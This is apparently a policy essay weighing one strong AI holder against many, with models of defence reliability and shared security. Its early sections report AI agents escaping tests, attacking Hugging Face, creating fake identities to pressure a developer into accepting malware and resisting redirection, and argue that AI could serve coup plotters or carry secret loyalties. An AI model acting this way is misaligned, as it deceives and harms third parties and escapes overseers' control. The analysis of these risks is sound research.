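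*AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that Anthropic's models had also escaped internal testing and hacked companies. In a later case outside the company, AISI was testing Mythos 5 on a simulated network when the model created fake identities and used them to press a real software developer to accept malware, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). Anthropic found the model very hard to divert, even after telling it that it was dealing with real people.

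These accidents required a capable model, a badly contained test and too little monitoring. Those conditions could coincide at any company with a strong model, whether or not it had a monopoly. The accidents are good evidence that central holders are fallible, but much weaker evidence that having more holders would be safer.

### Capture

There is no known case of a faction using AI to seize a government, so the worry about an AI-enabled coup rests on an argument:

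1. Seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, and their refusal has stopped some attempts.
2. Advanced AI could do enough of their work that the plotters would no longer need them.
3. The AI would obey the plotters, either because they openly command it or because someone secretly trained it to serve them.
4. The plotters would have much better AI than anybody who might resist.

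If all four premises hold, a small group could take power that it would once have needed an army to take.

The historical evidence for the first premise is stronger than any evidence so far for the second. Current models can write plans and break into computers, but holding a capital city also takes physical force. The danger is therefore greatest when the plotters already command some of that force and need AI only to replace the people who might refuse.

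The Hugging Face attack offers some evidence on the third. Wijk and his colleagues counted 533 agents active on the message board during the attack. More than 90% of them quickly joined in, even though they described the activity in their recorded reasoning as unethical and outside their task. One agent held back until another posted permission to go ahead. A few refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. These agents were running with reduced safeguards and were helping one another rather than a human leader. Still, it would be unwise to count on such systems to refuse an unlawful order as an officer might. Secret loyalties would be harder to study. OpenAI was slow to understand even what its agents were doing openly on its own servers, which suggests that a company might miss such loyalties.

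The fourth premise depends most on the form of central control. A monopoly on computing power would give its holder the necessary advantage, but a policy of keeping dangerous models from terrorists would not give anyone that advantage if several companies and countries still had models of similar strength.

### Abuse

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with added safeguards. Three days later, the US government sent the company an export-control order barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company shut off both models for everyone to make sure it complied.

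The government cited national security. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no details, but that the company understood officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) says that Amazon had alerted senior White House officials to such a method that day. Anthropic replied that the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws found this way were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted, so outsiders had little besides the company's account to judge the decision by.

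The Stimson Center, a foreign-policy research institute, suspects that politics played a part. The administration had recently clashed with Anthropic over the military use of Claude, and the institute warns that officials could use safety powers to punish a company that won't cooperate. The timing is consistent with that suspicion, but the institute has no direct evidence of that motive, and Amazon's warning gave officials a separate reason to act. Even if officials acted in good faith, the process was bad, because an unpublished order with no settled criteria gives the public no way to tell a mistaken safety decision from a punishment.

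The Commerce Department ended the order on June 30, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. Anthropic had said the recalled product was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Its other models kept working, so most of those people still had access to AI, but to a weaker model. Defenders may have lost more. Mozilla had used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, and Anthropic said that every day defenders use the ability that alarmed the government. Nobody has published how many repairs the suspension delayed. Foreign users also learned that the US government could cut them off, and the Stimson Center expects some countries to turn to Chinese models.

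A company can abuse its position without government involvement. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic routed suspected distillation requests to a weaker model without telling users. Researchers objected that Anthropic was misleading its customers. The company apologized and made the switch visible two days later.

### One strong holder or many weak ones

So premise 2 is true, at least for theft, accident and abuse. Whether spreading the technology would help depends on how many holders have to fail before harm occurs.

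A thief needs to steal the weights from only one holder, so adding holders can raise the risk of theft. As an illustration, suppose a single well-guarded company has a 5% chance each year of having its weights stolen, while ten companies with equivalent models would each have a 2% chance. If the ten companies' failures are independent, the chance that at least one has its weights stolen is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. To match the single company, each of the ten would have to cut its own risk to about 0.5%. The same arithmetic applies to accidents if each holder runs its own dangerous tests. In practice, small holders are likely to have worse security than large ones. Attackers already search the internet for badly protected AI models and use them to plan break-ins, as Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes.

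Publishing a model's weights removes the risk of theft only by giving everyone what a thief would have taken. It also gives up the kind of monitoring that led Anthropic to ban and report accounts using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes the case.

Withdrawal of a model works the other way, because users lose access only if every supplier withdraws. If each of two suppliers has a 10% chance of withdrawing its model, and the two decisions are independent, the chance of losing both is 1%. If one government can order both to stop, the chance goes back up to 10%. Two American companies are therefore poor backups for each other against an American government order. An open-weight model already on the user's own machines is a much better backup.

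Hugging Face needed such a backup in July. When its staff investigated the attack, the safeguards on leading closed models blocked some of the work because they misclassified it as an attack. The company used GLM-5.2 instead. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) adds that running the model on the company's own machines kept the attackers' data, and the stolen credentials in it, from leaving the company.

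A faction that captures the only advanced AI is much more dangerous than one with rivals of equal strength, so adding a second and third holder greatly reduces the danger of capture. A hundredth holder reduces it little further, and gives one more group a chance to steal the model or lose control of it.

### Split keys, auditors and rivals

A centre can also divide its own power, for example by requiring several keyholders to approve a dangerous action such as copying a model's weights. Suppose each keyholder has a 10% chance of being corrupt and approving what they shouldn't, a separate 10% chance of blocking what they should approve, and no influence over the others.

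| Approvals required | Chance of a wrongful approval | Chance of a wrongful block |
|---|---|---|
| One of one | 10% | 10% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Three of three | 0.1% | 27.1% |

Buterin's soft pause requires all three. Two of three is the better rule when both kinds of mistake are costly.

Split keys can stop a lone insider from stealing the weights. They are less effective against hackers who bypass the approval system, and would have done little in July, when the agents acted without asking for permission. They protect against capture only if the keyholders are independent, since a president who can dismiss two of the three effectively holds two keys. A second key might have mattered for the June order. Anthropic accepts that government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process set out in law. Requiring a court or an expert panel to confirm the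 order within days would have forced officials to show their evidence to that body.

Outside auditors can find accidents that a company would rather not discuss, if they get enough access. The METR and Redwood researchers spent six days at OpenAI, saw more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and took no payment from the company. But they studied mainly one week in July. The earlier warning signs, the breach of OpenAI's own systems and the planned repairs were outside their remit. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report, though they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, and thinks these could take weeks or months.

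Even a thorough investigation comes after the harm. Auditors who test models beforehand might prevent some of it, but they need access, and each additional person with access is another possible source of leaks. Their tests can also go wrong, as AISI's test of Mythos 5 did. And an auditor inside a company can't see a government's reasons for shutting down the company's model.

Competition between laboratories gives users alternatives and makes it harder for one faction to get far ahead, but it may also make each laboratory less careful. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote after leaving that AI leaders "can’t sacrifice velocity for security" because the competition is so intense. A licensed monopoly would face less of that pressure, but it would also have no competitor to expose its failures or take its customers.

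If the main worry is a stolen or runaway model, these checks together support having a few independent holders rather than a monopoly or general release. People who worry more about governments cutting off access have a stronger reason to want open weights.

### How diffusion can lead back to control

Wide access could create the powerful centre that its supporters fear. Buterin himself warns that decentralizing AI without strengthening defense risks either catastrophe or someone "positioning themselves as a protector" and staying in power for good. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan expect that if governments don't invest in resilience, policymakers will be forced into measures that are more burdensome and less effective. They recall that terrorism after the invention of dynamite helped expand the FBI's surveillance.

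American policy in 2026 shows how quickly this can happen. The Trump administration had favored light regulation of AI until Anthropic announced Mythos in April. By June 2 it had issued an executive order to screen selected frontier models for up to 30 days before release, and ten days later it sent the export-control order. It took these steps even though no terrorist had used the model to cause a disaster. If someone had carried out a mass-casualty attack with a model that anyone could download, the demand for control would probably have been much stronger. The government could not have recalled the model, so it would have had to watch the people and computers that might run it.

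This gives opponents of a strong centre a reason to accept a narrow restriction early, if it prevents the disaster that would lead to a broad one. They can reply that early restrictions tend to grow. The Stimson Center concedes that temporary limits may have been right for Mythos, but fears the precedent. It also thinks restricting access diverts money and attention from repairing vulnerable systems. It points out that while tightening access to AI, the administration also proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American computer networks.

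## How reliable defenses must be when many actors are capable

According to Premise 3, protecting targets can make harm tolerable even when many people can attack. The premise is hardest to support when a single successful attack would be a catastrophe, because the defenses must then stop every attempt for as long as the threat lasts.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument that ordinary defenses will sometimes not be reliable enough in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery.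 Secrecy would have failed, because other physicists would have made the same discovery, and no government could have removed the materials from circulation. Bostrom thinks civilization was lucky that real nuclear bombs are so hard to make.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, the world cannot reliably solve its gravest coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even if it greatly harmed them. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half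 in world GDP that lasts over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

- Type 1 ("easy nukes"): mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual will probably bring it about.
- Type 2a ("safe first strike"): a few powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do it.
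- Type 2b ("worse global warming"): very many people each gain from a slightly harmful act, and the combined harm is devastating.
- Type 0 ("surprising strangelets"): a technology has a hidden danger, and people who take ordinary care set it off by accident.

AI-enabled attacks by many capable actors would be what Bostrom calls a Type 1 vulnerability. Whether one exists depends on how easy an attack is and how much damage it does. Bostrom imagines a world in which a semi-skilled team of five needs a year to build one bulky nuclear device. Most cities would probably survive in that world. If the same team could instead release a biological agent that kills billions, he thinks civilization would probably last only a few years.

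Bostrom considers several milder responses to a Type 1 vulnerability and finds each too weak to rely on. Censorship only delays rediscovery. Controls on materials fail if the materials are already widely available, and punishment does not deter people who are willing to die. Shrinking the apocalyptic residual would also achieve little. Nobody knows, even to within a factor of a thousand, how many such people it would take to cause devastation with a given technology, so Bostrom guesses that halving their number would cut the risk by only 5 or 10%.

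That leaves preventive policing, meaning surveillance close enough to catch people while they prepare an attack. At the extreme, everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, software would watch the recordings, and officers would step in when it flagged something. This would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world GDP. Bostrom adds strong global governance because a single state that refused to police its people could shelter the attacker. He also thinks the system might have to be in place before the danger appears, since there might be only hours or days of warning. He acknowledges that it could entrench a tyranny, and he does not judge whether it would be worth the risk.

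The argument leaves room for defense. Bostrom considers a vulnerability closed once society can affordably keep the damage to an acceptable level, and he wants protective technologies to arrive before the dangerous ones.

### The chance that nothing gets through

How good such protection must be depends on how many people might attack. Suppose that *N* actors are capable of a catastrophic attack, and that each makes *a* attempts a year on average. Each attempt has a probability *q*, the leak rate, of getting through all the defenses. Over *T* years, the actors will make *NaT* attempts on average, of which *NaqT* will succeed. If attempts are independent and come at a steady average rate, the number of successes follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of rare, unconnected events. The chance of no success at all is then

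exp(−*NaqT*)

For a 90% chance of escape, *NaqT* can be no more than −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. Suppose each capable actor makes one attempt per thousand years on average (*a* = 0.001) and the danger lasts 50 years (*T* = 50). The highest acceptable leak rate, *q*, is then about 2.1/*N*.

| Capable actors | Attempts expected in 50 years | Highest leak rate for a 90% chance of escape | Chance of escape if defenses stop 99% of attempts |
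|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.21 | 99.5% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.00021 | 0.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 0.0000021 | practically zero |

A defense that misses one attempt in five is good enough against ten actors, but against a million it can miss only about one in 475,000.

Preventive policing has to meet the same standard. If it were the only protection against a million capable actors, the police could miss only about one attempt in 475,000. The formula therefore gives no reason to prefer policing to protecting targets. Having fewer capable actors would make the standard easier to meet with either approach, because the acceptable leak rate is inversely proportional to *N*.

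### Layers and common-mode failure

No single defense is likely to be that reliable, but several mediocre ones together might be if they fail independently. If one layer misses 10% of attacks and the next misses 10% of those that reach it, 1% get past both. Four such layers would miss one attack in 10,000, which is good enough for 10,000 actors in the illustration. Six would miss one in a million, enough for a million actors.

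A common-mode failure is one fault that defeats several defenses at once. Six security products might all contain the same flawed piece of software, for example, or six alarms might share a power supply. If a proportion *c* of attempts meet such a fault, the overall leak rate is

*q* = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₖ

where *q*₁ to *q*ₖ are the leak rates of the separate layers. However many layers there are, *q* cannot fall below *c*. If *c* is 1%, six layers that would otherwise miss one attack in a million miss slightly more than one in a hundred. With 10,000 actors, the chance of escape drops from 99.95% to less than 1%, and a seventh layer would barely change it. The money would be better spent on finding the shared fault.

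The calculation is different if the uncertainty is about whether the defenses have a lasting flaw. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they stop everything and a 10% chance that a hidden flaw lets 1% of attacks through. The average leak rate is then 0.1%, and the formula gives a 61% chance that no attack by 10,000 actors gets through. The correct figure is 90%, because if there is no flaw, it doesn't matter how many people attack. The formula is therefore too pessimistic when the main doubt is whether a flaw exists.

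Decentralized defense may have an advantage over a single worldwide surveillance system, where one fault might expose everyone. Separate owners can choose different products, so a fault in one product need not expose them all. This advantage disappears if they all buy from the same supplier.

### Sotos's model of how long civilizations last

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), the physician John Sotos applies nearly the same mathematics to the survival of civilizations. He assumes that *E* actors each have a means of ending civilization and a yearly probability *P* of using it. The chance of surviving *y* years is then (1 − *P*)^(*Ey*), and the median survival time is about 0.7/(*EP*) years.

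In his main model, the actors are independent, *E* and *P* stay constant, and the first attack always succeeds and ends civilization. The model leaves out the effects of near misses. It has no separate leak rate, so a defense counts as reducing *E*, the number of actors who still have a working means of attack.

Sotos puts *E* at about two today, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. To see how far biotechnology might raise it, he counted the people who published papers on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. He found about 1.56 million names, almost 180,000 of them on at least five papers. He says far fewer people engineer organisms, but he thinks a few innovations could quickly bring *E* to 10,000. If *P* were then one in ten million, civilization would have a 1% chance of ending within ten years and a median survival time of about 700 years. Sotos suggests this could explain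 why astronomers have found no other civilizations, since only one in 10²⁴ would remain after 80 times the median survival time.

The weak point is *P*, the rate at which a skilled person would try to end civilization. Counting authors gives a rough idea of how many people have the relevant skills, but Sotos has no data on *P*. With 10,000 actors and no defenses, the median survival time would be 25 days at the illustrative rate of one attempt per actor per thousand years, compared with 700 years at the lower rate.

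The assumption that *E*, the number of capable actors, stays constant is also doubtful. In a rough draft titled *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, Shovelain and Turchin (2018) object that cheaper technology keeps adding capable actors. In their example, 100 groups each pose a yearly risk of one in 100,000, and the total risk takes about 100 years to reach 10%. If the number of groups instead doubled every two years, Sotos's correction for growth implies that the risk would reach 10% in about ten and a half years and 50% in about sixteen. No technology can keep gaining users at that rate indefinitely, but because AI capabilities are getting cheaper, the assumption of a constant number of actors is hard to defend.

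Sotos doubts that defenses will keep up. Without vaccination beforehand, defenders would have to detect an attack, identify the agent, and then develop, test, manufacture, distribute and administer a remedy before the disease took hold. The defense fails if any of these seven steps fails. If each had a 95% chance of working, all seven would work only about 70% of the time. The sequence is therefore less reliable than any single step, unlike independent layers of defense, where only one has to work.

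Somebody must also decide in time to activate the defenses, and Sotos points out that an attacker could target that decision. If the same official must activate every layer, a delay is a common-mode failure that holds up all of them. Letting individuals decide when to use a remedy would avoid this, but Sotos thinks no government has ever trusted its population that much. Protection that runs all the time, such as air filtration, needs no such decision.

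### Who would try

Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, points out that a dangerous tool causes a catastrophe only when someone uses it through "error or terror". The value of *a* therefore depends on how many capable people are malicious or careless, and most of the historical evidence concerns malice.

That record contains few people who wanted to kill everyone. *Schar School Scholar Warns of Existential Threats to Humanity by Terrorists* (George Mason University, 2023) reports that the terrorism researcher Zachary Kallenborn thinks most terrorists have no interest in annihilation because they have supporters and goals. START, a terrorism research consortium, counts more than 200 terrorist uses of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear agents. Most caused few casualties, and only a handful caused mass casualties. *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) describes a database of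 517 events related to this kind of terrorism worldwide from 1990 to 2017, or about 18 a year.

In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) say they think that among eight billion people, a few will almost certainly want to end the world, because of mental illness, personal trauma or an unusual belief system. But one person would currently find this much harder to do than a group would, and the members of a group usually need a shared ideology. They found three plausible ones: the belief that a corrupt world must be destroyed to make way for a better one, the belief that nature would be better off without people, and an extreme form of the view that morality is about reducing suffering. They knew of no violent group that had explicitly adopted the third. They concluded that the ambition of such groups had far exceeded their ability, and that terrorists are extremely unlikely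 to threaten humanity's survival in the near to medium term.

The standard examples of groups that wanted to destroy humanity are less clear than they look. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and in 1995 it released sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Kallenborn and Ackerman say it was trying to start an apocalyptic war. But *Who shapes global risk?* (FJehn, 2026) cites interviews in which members said they expected outside powers to cause a nuclear apocalypse, and hoped to survive it and rule Japan. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism’s Existential Threat* says that RISE, a group in Chicago in the 1970s, did want to destroy humanity, but planned to repopulate the Earth with its own members. In 2025, a bomber influenced by an ideology opposed to human birth attacked a fertility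 clinic in Palm Springs, but used a conventional weapon.

All this is reassuring about the past, but it is weak evidence about a world in which the means of attack are easy to obtain. People who knew they could not succeed may never have tried, so they left no record. The need to recruit a group also stopped many disturbed individuals, but a capable AI system might replace the other members.

Almost nobody has had the means to end civilization so far. Suppose the two leaders in Sotos's count, along with their predecessors, have been able to do so for 60 years, which gives 120 years of opportunity in total. If each leader had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing it every year, there would still be an 89% chance that it hadn't happened. We therefore can't tell from the absence of a catastrophe whether the yearly chance is one in a thousand or one in ten million. The behavior of heads of state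 is also a poor guide to what a million strangers would do.

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. If capable actors were typical of the population and one in a million made an attempt each year, *a* would be 0.000001, and the acceptable leak rate for a million actors would be 0.21% instead of 0.00021%. But capable actors may not be typical. Years of scientific training probably screen out some dangerous people, although AI would remove that screening if it made the training unnecessary. Also, someone who learns a technique in order to kill with it is almost certain to try.

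The model also treats all capable actors as equally able. FJehn describes a model by Sandberg and Nelson in which a bioterrorist has to complete a series of difficult steps. Weak actors are more numerous, but powerful ones are so much more likely to complete every step that they account for more of the present risk. Suppose there are five steps, and a weak actor has a 10% chance of completing each while a strong one has a 60% chance. The strong actor is then about 7,800 times as likely to finish. An AI assistant that raised the weak actor's chance to 30% at every step would multiply the overall chance by 243, because it would weaken all at once the natural barriers that have protected society so far.

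Accidents are a separate reason for caution. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone ordering an attack. A low rate of terrorism is no evidence that such accidents will be rare. Sotos includes folly and ineptitude in *P* for this reason.

### Imitation, deterrence and learning

In the formula, attempts are independent, but one attack can inspire others. Bostrom expects that after the first nuclear attack in his easy-nukes world, many more people would think of doing the same. If the average number of attempts stays the same, clustering leaves more years without an attempt and slightly improves the chance of escaping disaster. Clustering is dangerous when publicity adds new attempts, or when simultaneous attacks overwhelm the same hospitals or repair crews and raise the leak rate for all of them.

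Good defenses may also reduce the number of attempts by making attacks likely to fail. Bostrom argues that deterrence would be inadequate even if the police were certain to catch every attacker, because some people don't care about punishment. But even a person who is willing to die for a cause may be unwilling to die in an attack that will probably fail. If a tenfold cut in the leak rate also halved the number of attempts, the expected number of successes would fall twentyfold. The size of this deterrent effect in practice is unclear. It depends on attackers knowing about the defenses and believing they work, and it doesn't apply to accidents.

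Failed attacks give defenders a chance to repair the weakness, provided they notice the attack and act on it, as OpenAI failed to do with the warning signs in May. If a single successful attack would end civilization, defenders can learn only from failed ones. Kallenborn and Ackerman note that would-be attackers also learn from past failures which mistakes to avoid. A hacker who owns a copy of a security product can also try thousands of attacks on it in private and launch only one that works. The leak rate for that attack could be close to 100%, even if the product stops 99.9% of the attacks in a standard test.

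Repairing one weakness may not help much if there are many others. Sotos gives an extreme example in which biology allows a million different attacks and defenders need a year to counter each. If the attacks appeared one after another, civilization would be exposed for a million years, even though every defense worked.

### When stopping 99% is enough

Most attacks cause limited losses, so a defense can be useful even if some attacks get through. In the illustration, 10,000 actors make 500 attempts over 50 years, and a defense that stops 99% of those attempts lets about five through. If each successful attack costs $10 million, the defense reduces the total loss from $5 billion to $50 million. If a single successful attack would end civilization, the same defense gives civilization a 0.7% chance of surviving the 50 years.

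The expected number of successful attacks multiplied by the damage from each must be tolerable. Limiting the damage from each attack is not enough by itself, because the losses add up. In Bostrom's easy-nukes world, each successful attack destroys one city. Five successes in 50 years would be horrifying, but civilization would continue. With a million capable actors and the same 99% defense, there would be about 500 successes, which could devastate civilization as surely as one engineered pandemic.

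Smaller disasters might also come first. Shovelain and Turchin suggest that such a disaster could stop technological progress before larger attacks became possible. They add that if the number of actors grew fast enough, many small attacks might happen together and amount to a global catastrophe. It would be unwise to rely on one disaster to prevent a worse one, but a less damaging warning could prompt defenders to act.

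Defenses can reduce the damage from successful attacks as well as their number. Sotos simplifies by assuming that every attack succeeds completely, but even an engineered disease would have to spread from person to person. In Buterin's example, cleaner air slows the spread of any disease, regardless of who released it or why. If such protection cut an outbreak's deaths from a billion to ten thousand, the attack would still count as a success in the formula but would no longer threaten civilization. The extreme leak rates in the table would then apply only to attacks that could also overcome this protection.

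## How separate defenses add up to shared safety

A leak rate describes the combined defenses against an attack, but under decentralized defense no single party runs all of them. Each party decides how much effort to put into protection, and everyone's safety depends on how those efforts combine, which is called the aggregation rule. Some rules let one careful party protect everybody, while others leave everybody exposed if a single party is careless.

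Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, explains three such rules with the example of a walled city. The economist Jack Hirshleifer had analyzed the same rules earlier. If the city's safety depends on the overall strength of one wall, the builders' efforts add up (total effort). If the wall varies in height and the enemy can climb the lowest stretch, only the smallest effort counts (weakest link). If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, the largest effort counts (best shot). For *n* parties making efforts *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the shared level of protection *F* is:

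- Total effort: *F* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ
- Weakest link: *F* = min(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ)
- Best shot: *F* = max(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ)

The chance that the system stays safe, *P*(*F*), rises with the level of protection, *F*, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. A party that values safety at *v* and pays *c* per unit of its own effort *x* has an expected payoff of *P*(*F*)*v* − *cx*. If it acts alone, it stops when a little more effort would cost it more than it would gain, without counting what its neighbors would gain.

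### Who contributes and who free rides

Suppose a bank, a university and a clinic each value safety at 10. A unit of effort costs the bank 1, the university 2 and the clinic 5, and the chance of safety is 1 − exp(−*F*). An organization paying for all the protection itself would stop when 10 × exp(−*F*) equals its cost per unit, *c*. The chance of safety would then be 1 − *c*/10, which is 90% for the bank, 80% for the university and 50% for the clinic.

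Under total effort, the bank brings the chance of safety to 90% on its own. That is more safety than the university or the clinic would have chosen to produce alone, so they contribute nothing. In Varian's total-effort model, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost always does all the work and the others free ride. Under weakest link, the party with the lowest ratio, here the clinic, determines the outcome. The bank and the university gain nothing by doing more than the clinic, so they match it and everyone gets a 50% chance of safety.

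The three organizations could do better by acting together, because safety is worth 30 to them combined. Under total effort, the bank would still do all the work, but would continue until the chance of safety reached 1 − 1/30, or 96.7%. Under weakest link, each extra unit of protection requires a unit of effort from each organization, at a combined cost of 8, so the best joint outcome is a chance of safety of 1 − 8/30, or 73.3%.

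| | Total effort | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|
| Acting separately | 90% | 50% |
| Best joint outcome | 96.7% | 73.3% |
| Acting separately, after the clinic's cost falls to 2 | 90% | 80% |

A product that cuts the clinic's cost from 5 to 2 raises the weakest-link outcome from 50% to 80% but doesn't change the total-effort outcome. Halving the bank's cost raises the total-effort outcome to 95% but leaves the weakest-link outcome at 50%. A weakest-link system therefore gains nothing from better tools for its best defender, but it can gain a lot from help for the organization with the highest costs.

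Under weakest link, the best joint outcome would lower the clinic's payoff from about 1.5 to 0.7, because the clinic would have to spend much more. The bank and the university would gain about 2.8 between them, so they could pay the clinic to make the extra effort and leave all three better off, but somebody would have to negotiate the deal.

Varian treats best shot as equivalent to total effort because only one party contributes in either case, but the two can differ when one party has already built a defense. Suppose the university has built a wall that gives an 80% chance of safety. The bank would add to that wall under total effort, but under best shot it would have to build a complete, higher wall of its own. That would mean spending 2.3 to gain 1, so the bank would build nothing. A best-shot system can therefore end up relying on a mediocre defender because that defender started first.

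Timing can also weaken a total-effort system. If only the bank and the university are involved and the bank must choose first, it can do nothing and leave the work to the university. The bank's payoff is then 8, compared with 6.7 if it did the work itself, but the chance of safety falls from 90% to 80%. Varian concludes that the party with less to gain relative to its cost should move first. The economist Simon Gächter and others tested this model in an experiment. In one version, contributions were lower when people moved in turn, as Varian predicts, but going first was less of an advantage than expected. Second movers were willing to punish a first mover who had contributed nothing.

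### Larger groups

When parties have different costs, adding more of them makes a total-effort system more reliable and a weakest-link system less reliable. A larger group is more likely to include somebody who can provide protection very cheaply, but also somebody who finds it very expensive. Suppose each party values safety at 10 and its cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 9. With the same formula for the chance of safety, the average outcomes when everyone acts separately are:

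| Number of parties | Total effort | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 70% | 30% |
| 15 | 85% | 15% |
| 79 | 89% | 11% |

Differences among the parties, rather than their number alone, make the weakest-link outcome worse. Varian finds that identical parties will choose the best joint level of protection under weakest link, however large the group, if they settle on the best outcome available to them. Under total effort, identical parties also provide the same amount of protection however many there are. This amount falls further below the best joint level as the group grows, because extra protection would benefit more parties but none of them has a reason to provide it.

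These results depend on one party being able to do everybody's work, which makes sense for a city wall but not for protection spread over many buildings. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) uses the average effort instead of the sum, so each of *N* parties gets only 1/*N* of the protection its effort creates. If everyone expects to lose 10 without protection and full protection costs 1, people acting separately will protect themselves only in groups of fewer than ten, because in larger groups each person's share of the benefit is smaller than the cost. The bank in the earlier example could protect a total-effort system by itself, but no single member can protect a large system that depends on the average.

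### What people do in experiments

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested whether people behave as these models predict. They noted that people free ride far less than traditional theory predicts, and suspected that one reason was the theory's assumption that contributions always add up. They had people contribute to a shared good under each of the three rules, either in turn or through simultaneous sealed bids. Theory predicts the least free riding under weakest link and the most under best shot. When people contributed in turn, the results strongly confirmed the predictions for all three rules. Sealed bids made cooperation harder, but people still made some progress toward the theoretical ideal.

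Weakest-link groups do better when people move in turn, probably because each player can see what earlier players did and match it. With sealed bids, players have to guess what others will do. Any equal level of effort, from zero up to the level the least willing player would choose, is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning nobody can do better by changing their choice alone. A group can therefore get stuck at zero even though everyone would prefer a higher level.

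The good results for weakest-link games also come from very small groups. Gillet and Van Vugt note that the prediction of efficient contributions held in two-player games, including Harrison and Hirshleifer's, and did well with three players, but did less well in larger groups. Grossklags and colleagues explain why size could matter even if all players are identical. If each player has a 1% chance of doing nothing, the chance that at least one does nothing is 2% with two players and 63% with a hundred. The other players then have good reason to stop wasting money on protection. An experiment with two people is therefore weak evidence that thousands of companies would cooperate.

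People in a laboratory also usually know how much protection they need and what it costs. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, ran an experiment in which a group had to reach a threshold without knowing exactly where it was. The uncertainty did more damage under weakest link than under total effort, because nobody could make up for one person's low contribution. Defenders against a new kind of attack face the same uncertainty, and they usually don't know each other's costs either. According to Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information and the "Weakest Link"*, even the best equilibrium under weakest link is inefficient when each party knows only its own costs.

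The evidence on best shot is less settled than Harrison and Hirshleifer's results suggest. *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* lists it among the games in which the simple theory of selfish players fails in the laboratory. If so, some people may contribute when the theory predicts they will free ride, but that is too unreliable a basis for protection against a catastrophe.

### When the attacker picks the easiest victim

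A criminal who wants to send spam needs some computers but doesn't care whose. Grossklags and colleagues model this as a weakest-target game, in which the attacker hits whoever has the least protection and leaves everybody else unharmed. In a weakest-link game, by contrast, the least protected party exposes the whole group.

Each player can spend money on protection, which makes a successful attack less likely, or on self-insurance, such as backups, which reduces the loss. In the harshest version of the game, the attacker always succeeds against the least protected player. No set of fixed choices is stable. If everyone has the same protection, any player can avoid the attack by buying slightly more, and whoever falls behind then has a reason to overtake the others. When protection becomes too expensive to be worth it, someone gives up, and the others can safely cut their spending to just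 above that player's. The only equilibrium is for players to choose their level of protection at random. They can spend a lot this way, but the attacker will still always succeed against one of them.

A player in this game sometimes gives up on protection and buys full self-insurance instead. The probability of doing so is

1 − (*c*/*pL*)^(1/(*N* − 1))

where *c* is now the cost of full self-insurance, *p* is the chance of an attack, *L* is the loss and *N* is the number of players. If self-insurance costs 40% of the expected loss *pL*, the probability is 60% with two players, about 20% with five and 2% with fifty. In a large group, players increasingly gamble that somebody else will be weaker.

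The outcome is much better if good protection can stop an attack even on the least protected player. If full protection costs no more than full self-insurance, and self-insurance costs less than the expected loss, everyone buys full protection and has no reason to change. If protection costs more than self-insurance, there is again no stable set of fixed choices. A cheap, effective defense can therefore make neighbors safer instead of drawing them into a wasteful race.

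AI could also change how attackers choose victims. When each attack takes effort, it makes sense to pick the easiest victim. But if attacks take so little effort with AI that a criminal can try everybody at once, being better protected than the neighbors no longer helps unless the protection stops the attack.

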